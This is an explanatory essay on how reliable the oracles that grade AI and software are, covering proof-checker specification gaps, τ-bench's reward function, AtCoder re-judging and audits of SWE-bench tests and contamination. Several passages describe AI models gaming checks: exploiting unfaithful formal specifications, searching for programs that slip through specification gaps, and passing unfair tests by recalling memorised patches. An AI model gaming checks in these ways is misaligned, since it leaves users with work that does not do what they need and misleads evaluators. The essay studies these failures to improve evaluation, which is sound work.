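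The IronFleet specification had a gap much like those in the sorting example. A client that gets no reply will resend its request, so a server needs to recognise the repeat, or it might take the same payment twice. IronFleet's servers did this, but the specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had never understood the specification to include this guarantee, and they added a comment to the code saying so. Whether or not this counts as a bug, a user who assumed that verification covered repeated requests would have been mistaken.

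Two of the three tool bugs could let incorrect programs pass. Both were in software around the core verifier, and Fonseca and colleagues did not examine the core itself. Amrollahi and colleagues say such errors in the core of a proof checker have been rare over decades, but give no count.

We can't estimate how often verified programs fail from 16 bugs in three prototypes, but the bugs do support Paulson's view that testing still has a place. Fonseca and colleagues built tools to test the unverified parts and the specifications, and the tools detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

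### Formal statements of theorems

A proof checker comes closer to being a perfect oracle in mathematics than in software, because a theorem doesn't depend on a network or a disk. If Kempe had written his proof of the four colour theorem for a checker, it would have rejected the flawed step. But someone still has to translate the theorem into a formal language, and a small mistake in the translation can make a hard theorem trivial.

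For example, the twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A correct formal version is that for every number *n* there is a number *p* such that *p* > *n* **and** both *p* and *p* + 2 are prime. Suppose someone instead writes that for every *n* there is a *p* such that **if** *p* > *n*, then both *p* and *p* + 2 are prime. Choosing *p* = *n* proves this, because *n* is not greater than itself, and logicians count an "if" statement with a false condition as true. The checker would accept the proof, even though it establishes nothing about primes.

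A slip can also turn a true theorem into a false formal statement. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 1³ = 1³, so a version that doesn't exclude zero is false and cannot be proved. This mistake is less dangerous than the first because people who fail to find a proof have a reason to check the statement for errors.

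Language models can now translate informal statements into formal ones (autoformalization). Amrollahi and colleagues see an unfaithful translation as the only realistic way to game a proof checker, and the risk is greater if the same model writes both the statement and the proof. They don't estimate how often this happens. They chose their six SWE-Bench specifications from about twenty attempts, and some of the others relied on assumptions that didn't carry over to the surrounding code. This suggests that faithful translation is hard even for experts, though it doesn't give an error rate.

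In Amrollahi and colleagues' experiment on Verina and VeriBench, the benchmark supplied each specification, so the models couldn't make their task easier by weakening it. The benchmark's makers could still have made mistakes, and Amrollahi and colleagues want human experts to review each specification before anyone uses it. A reviewer can leave the proof to the checker but has to read the statement and every definition it depends on, since a wrong definition of "prime" would change the theorem without changing its wording. In another benchmark, CLEVER, models write specifications that must match a reference specification. That helps only if the reference is right, and checking it against another reference would raise the same question about that one.

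Fonseca and colleagues suggest proving things about the specification. For the twin prime conjecture, a reviewer could check whether the formal statement implies that there is a pair of twin primes above 1,000. Unlike the faulty version, the correct one implies this.

### The errors that remain

A proof does not rely on a sample of inputs, and a sound checker rejects any proof with a mistake in its argument. But the specification may still be wrong, just as the calendar rule is the wrong specification for Excel's date system, and an assumption about the checker, compiler or machine may be false.

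The oracle therefore has no false accepts when the target property is "satisfies this specification" and the assumptions hold, but it can have them when the target property is "does what its users need". Suppose 3% of the programs it accepts satisfy their specification but lack something their users need, and another 1% fail because an assumption is false. Then 4% of the accepted programs don't do what their users need, and rechecking the proofs won't reduce that figure. It may rise if a system keeps generating programs until the checker accepts one, because a program that exploits a gap in the specification may be easier to find than one that meets users' needs.

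## What an audit of an oracle can establish

Even a proof checker can accept a program that doesn't do what its users need, so anyone who relies on an oracle has reason to ask how often it is wrong. Auditors can estimate this by using a better method to rejudge a sample of outputs, or by giving the oracle cases whose correct verdict they already know.

In re-judging, the auditor draws a random sample of outputs that the oracle has already judged. A better but still fallible judge, called the reference standard, then judges each output without seeing the oracle's verdict, and the auditor counts the disagreements. The sample has to include both accepted and rejected outputs so that the auditor can find both false accepts and false rejects.

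Suppose an oracle accepted 9,000 programs and rejected 1,000. An auditor re-judges 100 of the accepted programs and finds 2 false accepts, then re-judges 100 of the rejected programs and finds 10 false rejects. Applied to all 10,000 programs, these rates give about 180 false accepts and 100 false rejects, so roughly 2.8% of the verdicts are wrong. Dividing the 12 errors by the 200 re-judged cases would give 6%, which is too high because rejected programs make up half the sample but only a tenth of the total.

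Known-answer testing doesn't need past verdicts. An auditor could give a leap-year oracle one correct program and one that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4, then see whether the oracle accepts the first and rejects the second. Auditors can also plant faults in the oracle to see whether their own checks detect them. Programmers use the same technique, called mutation testing, to find out how good an ordinary program's tests are.

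Re-judging can reveal mistakes that nobody expected, but a small sample will probably miss rare ones. Known-answer tests can check for a rare mistake only if somebody has thought of it.

### Planting faults in a reward function

Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, deliberately broke an oracle, the reward function of τ-bench. Empty responses once outscored a real agent on this benchmark of customer requests. Each task comes with a reference solution, a list of actions such as changing an order in a shop's database. The reward function compares the database the agent left behind with the one the reference solution would have produced, and checks the agent's replies for certain text.

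Chen wrote eight checks on the reward function.

| Check | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Unchanged state | Calling the function leaves the database as it was |
| Repeatability | Two calls give the same verdict and leave the same state |
| Order | The verdict doesn't depend on which runs the function scored earlier |
| Failure | If the function crashes partway, it restores the database and reports the error |
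| Final state | After a session ends, the database still holds what the agent left |
| Known failure | An agent that does nothing, or says the right words without taking the right actions, fails |
| Known success | The reference solution passes |
| Known alternative | An accepted alternative spelling of a required answer passes |

Chen calls the first five checks invariants. They should hold for every task, so the auditor can apply them without knowing the right verdict. The last three are controls with known answers. An auditor needs both, since a function that always returns "pass" and never touches the database would satisfy all five invariants.

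To measure how well the checks work, Chen wrote 21 faulty variants of the reward function, covering seven types of fault, such as ignoring the database or rejecting an answer over its spelling. Chen tried each variant in τ-bench's retail tasks, its airline tasks and a small artificial domain, for a total of 63 combinations. In six of them, the faulty variant behaved the same as the original on Chen's probes. The checks detected 54 of the other 57, and they didn't flag the correct version in any setting.

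The three misses were the same variant in each setting, a function that suppresses its own errors. The failure check works only if the function visibly crashes, so when the function hid the crash, the check recorded "not applicable" instead of an alarm. Chen points out that a summary by fault type would have concealed this miss, because the checks caught some variants of all seven types.

Chen warns against treating 54 out of 57 as a 95% detection rate for unknown faults. Chen invented the variants, so they aren't a sample of the faults that programmers make. The retail and airline tasks also share a reward function, so the 57 combinations are far from independent.

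Planted faults also give no information about false alarms, which an auditor can measure only on cases without a fault. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) makes this point about a company that tested its own auditing tool on 60 clean cases as well as on planted faults. None of the clean cases set off an alarm.

### A correct verdict and a wrong score

The fault Chen found in τ-bench itself is that the reward function doesn't restore the agent's database after grading. The function resets the database and runs the reference solution in it to work out the right final state. Its verdict is still correct because it takes a fingerprint of the agent's database before the reset. The fault doesn't affect τ-bench's own software, which uses that verdict and doesn't read the database again.

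Chen's own evaluation software did read the database again when it scored each run separately after the session had ended. By then the database already held the reference solution, so the software compared the reference solution with itself. An agent that only said goodbye would pass the database check. Chen attributes the unsafe side effect to τ-bench and the second reading to the study's own software, and doesn't claim that τ-bench inflates its own success rates.

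Chen couldn't repeat the 4,320 affected runs, because the company serving the models offered no way to reproduce a run exactly. But the records listed every action the agents took, so Chen replayed them in a clean database and compared the result with the reference solution. The number of runs that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883. The success rate, which also depends on the text of the replies, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%.

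All 1,244 changed verdicts went from pass to fail. If the replay's verdicts are all correct, Chen's software had no false rejects but accepted 1,244 of the 1,491 failed runs, a false accept rate of 83%.

The errors also changed the ranking of the four agents. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest recorded success rate, 98.0%, but fell to third after correction, with about 64%. Qwen3.7-Plus moved from second to first with 73.1%, although its lead over Qwen3.8-Max was too small to be sure of. The agents lost between 24.0 and 33.6 percentage points, so subtracting the same amount from every score would not have corrected them.

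An auditor who re-judged only the verdicts τ-bench returns would have found nothing wrong, but Chen's check on the final state exposes the fault. When Chen put the fault back into the repaired function, the check flagged every task sampled from both of τ-bench's domains.

The replay itself could be wrong, so Chen tested it on known answers too. In 137 runs, the agent had reached its step limit, and the fault couldn't have affected the verdict. The replay reproduced all 137 verdicts and, character for character, all 33,402 responses that the agents had received from their tools.

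A matching replay is evidence only about what was compared. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. In one case, two replays had the same printed output, database changes and verdict. But when both were then sent the same request to reset a password, their databases ended up different because their random number generators had been in different states. This matters less for Chen's correction, since the final database is exactly what τ-bench grades.

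Liu and Lu also found a side effect in AppWorld like the one in τ-bench. In 10 runs, calling the oracle changed which data a later export read, so the export no longer matched the original record. They found no evidence that the oracle's grades were wrong. Chen had tried to apply the eight checks to AppWorld but couldn't construct the correct final state without using the benchmark's own software, and so reports no detection rate for it.

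### Re-judging accepted programs

The contest platform AtCoder keeps its tests hidden, and researchers use its verdicts as ground truth when they train and evaluate language models. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) re-judged 20,375 C++ programs that AtCoder had accepted for 106 problems, up to 200 per problem.

AI coding agents wrote new tests. The main results come from OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4. For each problem, the agent wrote up to 50 test inputs using the problem statement and one accepted solution, without seeing AtCoder's tests or the programs under audit.

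A program that fails a new test isn't necessarily faulty. The expected output may be wrong or, as in some of the tests that Liang and colleagues examined, the input may be invalid. Xie and colleagues therefore put every failure through a chain of checks before they certified the program as buggy:

1. *Consensus.* They ran eight accepted solutions on the input and took the majority's output as the expected one. One of the eight was the solution the agent had seen.
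2. *Repetition.* They ran the program again on a single fixed machine and dropped any failure that didn't recur.
3. *A larger vote.* They ran 80 accepted programs for the same problem and withdrew the flag if the majority sided with the flagged program. Slow but simple "brute-force" programs, which try every possibility, were there to settle disputes.
4. *Rounding.* They withdrew flags that came only from small differences between decimal numbers.
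5. *Legality.* A program called a validator checked that the input obeyed the rules in the problem statement. A language model had written each validator from the statement alone, without seeing the inputs it would judge.

The chain removed about a fifth of the flags.

| Stage | Programs still flagged |
|---|---|
| Failed one of Codex's tests but passed AtCoder's tests on correctness | 746 |
| After removing 10 that AtCoder's tests caught for running too slowly | 736 |
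| After removing 7 whose failure did not recur | 729 |
| After removing 125 that the larger vote supported | 604 |
| After removing 15 rounding differences | 589 |
| After the legality check, which removed none | 589 |

Some of the certified bugs are very simple. In a problem about finding repeated stretches in a string, one accepted program returned 0 instead of 1 for "aa" because it didn't record a repeat it had found at the very start.

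The 589 programs are 2.9% of the accepted programs in the audit. The true share of accepted programs that are faulty is probably higher, because Codex's tests miss bugs too. When Xie and colleagues put the findings of four other agents through the same checks, the total rose to 906, so Codex had missed at least 317. The legality check mattered much more here, eliminating 1,094 programs that had failed only on illegal inputs, more than survived.

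The new tests weren't better than AtCoder's overall. Codex's tests accepted 1,136 programs from a separate set that AtCoder's tests had rejected. Xie and colleagues recommend using the agents' tests alongside the official ones.

### The 125 withdrawn flags

Of the 125 flags that the larger vote overturned, 123 came from a single problem, AtCoder's abc164_e. Xie and colleagues had flagged those 123 accepted programs based on the eight reference solutions. When they ran all 200 accepted programs in the problem's sample, the majority agreed with the flagged programs, so they concluded that the eight solutions were the outlier and withdrew all 123 flags. Without this step, about a sixth of the reported bugs would have come from a mistake about one problem.

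They also tested how many reference solutions the method needs. One solution reproduced 92.5% of the 589 certified failures and three reproduced all of them, so they describe eight as more than enough. But the test used only failures that had already survived the eight-solution vote, and they acknowledge that eight weren't enough on abc164_e.

The larger vote wasn't independent of the programs it was used to check. The 123 flagged programs were among the 200 voters, so if they agreed with one another, they formed a majority on their own. The result would have been the same if the eight solutions had been right and most of the accepted programs had shared a bug. Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

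A second experiment by Xie and colleagues shows that a larger vote can be wrong. They used recent problems from another contest site, Codeforces, with three accepted human solutions as the reference, and had a panel of programs written by language models vote on the expected outputs. The panel's answer differed from the reference in 15 cases. Brute-force programs confirmed the human solutions in 13 of these. The inputs in the other two were too large for brute force, and Xie and colleagues decided them in favour of the human solutions by argument. The vote went wrong because several models had made the same mistake, and their programs outvoted the correct answer.

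A bigger vote is therefore a reason to look again, but it can't settle which answer is right. A brute-force program is better evidence because it solves the problem in a different way. Withdrawing the 123 flags was the cautious choice, at least for the published count. If some of those flags were genuine bugs, 589 is too low.

### How much a clean sample proves

Xie and colleagues then checked their own audit. One of them examined 202 of the 906 certified findings and overturned none. Some of the 906 could still be wrong, because a sample can miss errors.

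Suppose a share *p* of the findings is wrong. The chance that *n* independent findings are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. If the true error rate were higher than that, a sample with no errors would occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/*n* is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who report operations without complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can conclude only that the risk is probably below 3%.

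For 202 findings with no errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.49%. Xie and colleagues report 1.87% because they used the Wilson interval, another standard method. When a sample contains no errors, the Wilson upper limit is *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here that is 3.84/205.84. Most of the difference arises because the rule of three allows a 5% chance that the true rate is above the limit, while a two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% at each end.

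A 1.87% limit on false flags among certified findings means that at most about 17 of the 906 are mistaken. The limit does not cover bugs the agents missed.

The limit also depends on how carefully the auditor looked for errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises anyone who reads that a drug had no serious side effects to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they searched for side effects. An auditor who notices only half of all errors should double the limit.

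### Clustered errors

These formulas assume that each case is independent, but an oracle's errors often come in groups. One wrong entry in an answer table can produce a wrong verdict on every program, as the eight solutions for abc164_e apparently did 123 times.

The 729 flags that reached the larger vote came from about 75 problems. An auditor who picked 10 of these problems at random and checked every flag in them would have had an 87% chance of missing abc164_e, in which case they would typically have checked about 80 flags. If none of the 80 was wrong, the rule of three would put the error rate below 4%. But the flags from abc164_e made up 17% of the total. An auditor who drew 80 flags individually from the full list would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of drawing none from abc164_e.

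Statisticians allow for clusters by using a smaller effective sample size. If an auditor judges *n* cases, *m* from each cluster, they give about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent cases, where *ρ* measures how similar the cases in a cluster are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than any other cases, and 1 if they are always all right or all wrong. The table shows the effect on a clean sample of 200 verdicts, 10 from each of 20 problems.

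| *ρ* | Equivalent independent cases | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 105 | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 36 | 8.3% |
| 1 | 20 | 14% |

(The last row uses the exact calculation because 20 is too few for the rule of three.) The auditor can't estimate *ρ* from a sample without errors, because it contains no evidence about whether errors come in groups. The estimate has to come from elsewhere, and abc164_e is a good reason not to assume that *ρ* is zero.

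Xie and colleagues limited how many findings they drew from each problem, which spread the 202 findings over more problems. They also weighted the findings so that no single problem would dominate the estimate. But one finding can then stand for many others. Suppose one problem supplied 90 of the 906 findings, 30 of those were mistaken, and the auditor judged three of the 90. The 30 mistakes would be 3.3% of all the findings, well above the reported limit of 1.87%, but the auditor would have a 29% chance of seeing none of them. The reported limit treats the 202 findings as independent and equally weighted, so it is probably somewhat too low.

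### The outputs an auditor sampled

The AtCoder audit covered 8.9% of the accepted C++ programs for its 106 problems. Xie and colleagues took the first 200 programs for each problem rather than a random sample. They left out problems with more than one right answer and didn't count programs that were merely too slow. They say their count applies to this sample and don't use it to estimate a rate for all of AtCoder.

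An oracle's error rate can change even if nobody changes the oracle, because it catches some kinds of mistake more easily than others and the mix of mistakes can change. Suppose a test suite misses 1% of faulty programs that crash and 40% of those that go wrong only at the edge of the allowed range. If 90% of the faulty programs in an audit crash, the false accept rate is 4.9%. If the next group of programs comes from better programmers, and only half of the faulty programs crash, the rate rises to 20.5%.

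In experiments by Xie and colleagues, a single randomly generated test caught more of the faulty programs written by people than a single test written by an agent did. Among faulty programs written by language models, the agent's test did better, catching 22.3% against 17.5%. The two groups also involved different problems, so the reversal may not be due to who wrote the programs. But an auditor who saw only one group and assumed the result held for the other would have been wrong about which kind of test catches more.

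Drug researchers have the same difficulty with groups of patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that they can apply the rule of three to subgroups, such as patients of a particular age, using each subgroup's own *n*. If 300 patients take a drug without a serious reaction, the limit is 1%. If only 40 of them are over 75, the limit for that group is 7.5%. Similarly, 1,000 clean verdicts on short student programs are weak evidence about long programs by language models, and no formula can make up for the missing cases.

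### What the legality check leaves open

Every certified finding in the AtCoder audit depends on a validator correctly accepting the input as legal. Xie and colleagues miss a real bug if the validator is too strict, and may blame a program for failing on an input it never had to handle if the validator is too lenient.

As a test, each validator had to accept all of AtCoder's own inputs and reject an empty one. A model from a different family, which hadn't seen the validators, then wrote inputs that they should reject. It wrote 354 malformed inputs for 25 problems, and for 18 problems it wrote 62 inputs that had the right format but broke a rule, such as a "tree" containing a loop. The validators rejected all of them. For the 62 rule-breaking inputs, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 4.8% on the rate of wrong acceptances. But if a validator that wrongly accepts one input tends to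 accept others, the number of problems is a better guide than the number of inputs, and 18 problems give a limit of about 15%.

One of the researchers also compared each validator with its problem statement and found no errors in how it encoded the rules. Xie and colleagues note that only one person made this check, afterwards and without being blind to the study. They say that passing a validator "does not establish semantic ground truth". A validator can enforce only the rules that the statement declares, and the statement may be ambiguous. An input may be legal under one reading and illegal under another, so a program that fails on it may be faulty under only the first.

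## What repeated audits of the SWE-bench coding tests found

AtCoder's problem statements were written for judging programs, though they may be ambiguous. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, takes its tasks from the everyday work of software projects, where the only description of what the program should do may be a few lines from a puzzled user. Researchers have audited its tests repeatedly since 2024, and many tasks that passed one audit have failed the next.

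### How a repaired fault becomes a task

When users of an open-source program find a fault, they describe it in a post called an issue. A programmer then writes a patch, a set of changes to the code, and submits it to the project's maintainers as a pull request, often with tests that show the fault is gone. SWE-bench contains 2,294 of these repairs from 12 Python projects. For each task, a model receives the issue and the code from before the repair, but not the original patch or the tests, and has to write its own patch.

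The oracle consists of two sets of tests. The "fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and pass once the original patch is applied, so they check whether the fault is fixed. The "pass-to-pass" tests pass both before and after the original patch, so they check whether a model's patch has broken anything else. A model's patch counts as a solution only if it passes both sets.

The programmer who wrote the tests wanted to check one particular repair, so the tests can reject other repairs that would have satisfied the user. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user filed an issue saying that a function ignored a setting called "copy". The maintainers decided to retire the setting, and the test requires a warning about this in their exact words, so a patch that simply made the setting work would fail. The issue doesn't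 mention a warning, and the model can't read the discussion where the maintainers agreed on the wording.

### From 1,699 tasks to 500

To remove such tasks, OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's makers and 93 software developers, who reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue left out too much information and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or higher from any one developer was enough to discard the task.

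The developers' review removed 68.3% of the tasks. They flagged 61.1% for unfair tests and 38.3% for vague issue descriptions, with many flagged for both. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new tasks were easier on average, but OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the developers had removed impossible tasks.

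Both questions were about false rejects. Developers could add a note if they thought a test was easy to cheat, but nobody asked them to rate whether the tests would accept a wrong patch, so the name "Verified" could easily mislead readers about what they checked.

### The tasks a model kept failing

By early 2026, progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests were to blame. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks.

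| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require details that a correct patch doesn't need | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check for things the issue never asked for | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has narrow tests. The task is to add type information to the diagrams pylint draws. The original programmer happened to put part of the fix in a new function called get_annotation, which the tests import by name. A patch that draws the right diagrams using a differently named function therefore fails at the import, before the tests check any diagrams.

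The tests for one task from sympy, a mathematics library, check more than the task describes. The function nthroot_mod solves equations of the form *x*ⁿ = *a* (mod *p*), and the issue reports that it misses the solution *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. The original pull request fixed this and two other issues, and its tests cover all three, but the task description includes only the first. OpenAI found that models often fixed that issue but failed on the other two.

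The 59.4% figure is the share of faulty tasks among the 138 that OpenAI audited, all of which o3 had failed to solve consistently. Unfair tests are one cause of such failures, so this rate can't be applied to SWE-bench Verified as a whole. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum because the audit didn't cover the other 362. Since o3 solved those consistently, their tests probably don't reject many correct patches. But they could easily accept wrong ones, and o3's success is no evidence against that.

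The reviewers removed about 1,160 tasks, but 82 faulty tasks got past three reviewers each. If every removed task was faulty, the review caught about 93% of the faulty tasks, and otherwise it caught fewer. Even a filter that caught 93% would leave faults in about one in six of the remaining tasks, because so few tasks in the original benchmark were sound.

Epoch AI, a research institute that also runs the benchmark, had called Verified's error rate "relatively low". That description is defensible when comparing a model that scores 30% with one that scores 60%. But a model that solved every sound task and none of the 82 faulty ones would score 83.6%, so the benchmark could measure little improvement beyond 80.9%.

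### Two counts of the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) had introduced it as a harder benchmark with 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, all "human-verified". Scale Labs, which developed Pro, also added written requirements to each issue, which should help with problems like the name get_annotation. The best models scored over 70% on Verified but only about 23% on Pro, a drop Scale Labs attributed to Pro's greater difficulty and realism.

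Eight months later the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had reached 80.3%. OpenAI audited those tasks as well, found familiar faults, and withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one task in which the instructions call for a single space but the hidden test requires two.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of 286 tasks flagged by an automated filter, which had examined each task's instructions, its tests and some models' attempts at it. In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task several times and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers judged each flagged task and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1% of the benchmark.

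Besides giving different totals, the two reviews reached different verdicts on between 49 and 123 of the 286 tasks, depending on how far their lists overlap. Their categories for what was wrong overlapped in only 74% of cases.

One reason may be that the reviewers had different information. The agents could search the project's code and run its tests, so they could sometimes work out a requirement that the instructions had omitted. The engineers first judged each task from the instructions, the tests and the original patch. A task that looks impossible from those materials can be fair to someone who reads the surrounding code. Whether it counts as broken then depends on how much a programmer can reasonably be expected to infer.

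The engineers and the agents, whose reviews were OpenAI's two reference standards, disagreed most about tests that check too little and so falsely accept incomplete patches. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69), and the agents in 4.1% (about 30).

The reviews weren't independent either. Both covered only the tasks that the filter had flagged, and the engineers could consult the filter's analysis after forming their first opinion. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, which in effect treats the 445 unflagged tasks as sound. If a tenth of those were broken too, the estimate would rise by six percentage points. Engineers could have checked a random sample of the unflagged tasks. If they had checked 60 and found no faults, the rule of three would have put the share of broken tasks in that group below about 5%.

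*SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a separate attempt to repair the benchmark, has a similar gap because it refined 102 tasks that earlier audits and public complaints had identified. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) instead had experts audit every task and discarded any task whose tests were at fault.

### Patches that pass and are still wrong

The February audit started from tasks that a model had failed, so it was a poor way to look for false accepts. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) instead examined 877 patches that three AI tools had written and that Verified's tests had accepted.

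One weakness in SWE-bench's scoring is that it runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, not all the project's tests. When Wang and colleagues ran the rest, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed a test that the original patch passed. The count excludes unstable tests and tests that check only code formatting.

Wang and colleagues next compared each patch's behaviour with that of the original patch. They had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, write tests for the affected functions, then looked for tests that one patch passed and the other failed. They found at least one such test for 260 patches (29.6%).

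The original patch is only a pseudo-oracle here, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

One of the incorrect patches was for a task in which sympy wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation turned off. The original programmer corrected the check. The AI tool's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off, which removed the error but also let sympy accept points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

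In one undecided case, a user of the plotting library matplotlib couldn't save a figure to a file because part of it, the canvas, couldn't be stored. Both the original patch and the AI tool's patch let the user save the figure, but only the original makes the canvas available after the figure is reloaded. The issue doesn't specify whether the user needs the canvas then. Three developers had each judged this issue clear enough to keep when they selected Verified's tasks.

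Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of the accepted patches are incorrect, which inflates the tools' scores by about six percentage points. This estimate counts none of the undecided patches as incorrect, and counting all of them would raise it to about 31%. Inspecting more patches wouldn't narrow this range much, because the missing information is what the users wanted. The 11% also leaves out any faulty patches that both the project's tests and GPT-4o-mini's tests missed.

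### What maintainers would merge

Project maintainers expect more from a patch than passing tests. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 AI-written patches. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch or request changes, without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

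They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68%. METR used this rate as a baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Patches that failed the tests counted as rejected.

On this adjusted scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower in the maintainers' reviews than on the tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. The baseline comes from 47 patches, so it is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 54% to 80%. Across that range, the adjusted score of the model listed at 50% could be anywhere from 43% to 63%.

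METR's "roughly half" is much higher than Wang and colleagues' 11%, but the two figures measure different things. The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the fault or broke other code, and those patches are incorrect. They rejected others because the code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, though such a patch may do everything the user asked. It is a false accept if the target property is "the project could adopt this as it stands", but not if it is "this fixes the fault".

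A reviewer's rejection doesn't prove that a patch is faulty. Reviewers turned down about a third of the human patches, even though a maintainer had accepted each one before. All of these patches also pass the tests, because SWE-bench's makers chose tests that they pass. It would therefore be wrong to treat half of a model's score on Verified as its true rate of correct patches.

METR doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, while a human contributor normally gets comments and revises. The maintainers couldn't run the automated checks they normally rely on, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. But the gap between the test results and the maintainers' judgments matters for anyone who uses the scores to forecast what AI can do. METR also estimated the length of task each model could complete half the time, measured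 by how long a person would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments, though METR warns that these estimates are unstable.

METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that the tests had rejected, covering 27 issues. They found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This is limited evidence that the tests are fair, because METR didn't choose the patches at random and most failed patches are probably wrong. OpenAI's 138 tasks were much better suited to finding unfair tests.

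### Solutions the models had already seen

If a model saw the original patch during training, even a correct patch from it is weak evidence that it could fix a bug nobody has fixed before. OpenAI warned of this problem, known as contamination, in 2024, because SWE-bench's tasks come from public websites that language models also train on.

By 2026, OpenAI had evidence that a model's prior knowledge of a project could help it pass the tests. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the issue doesn't explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning shows it recalling that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1.

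OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task in Verified, over 15 turns, to see what they remembered. Another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answers away. The three questioned models could each reproduce details of some original patches, including exact lines of code, which shows that they had seen some of the solutions. These examples don't show how many tasks each model remembered or how much this raised its score.

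Contamination can also help a model pass the unfair tests. The pylint issue doesn't contain enough information to deduce the name get_annotation, but a model that has memorized the original patch can supply it. Such a model can therefore outscore a better programmer on a task with a narrow test.

Other researchers have tried to separate memory from skill by withholding the code. In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025), models had so little information that finding the files to edit should have been logically impossible, yet they were six times better at it on Verified than on other benchmarks. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a similar experiment in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on Verified and up to 53% elsewhere. Because models did this well elsewhere, they can probably often guess a file from the issue alone, so only the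 excess on Verified is a sign of memory. Some of that excess may come from knowing a famous project well rather than from remembering the repair.

Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, estimated the effect on scores by removing tasks where the model could complete distinctive snippets of the project's code, which suggests it had trained on that project, and where the repair was already in the public code when the model's training period ended. For Verified tasks that would take a developer one to four hours, the success rates of the ten best entries fell by more than a fifth.

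This result rests on few tasks, because only 45 in Verified would take longer than an hour. The tasks left after the filtering may also be harder for unrelated reasons. Wu and colleagues found that the drop shrank from 40% for 2023 entries to 5% for 2025 entries, and they take this as a sign that newer models rely less on memory. If they are right, OpenAI went too far in concluding that gains on Verified no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real-world ability.

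According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screens Verified and Pro for signs of memorisation and excludes the flagged tasks from its headline scores. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) wants leaderboards to publish a second score on any cleaner subset so readers can see the difference.

### Solutions found during the test

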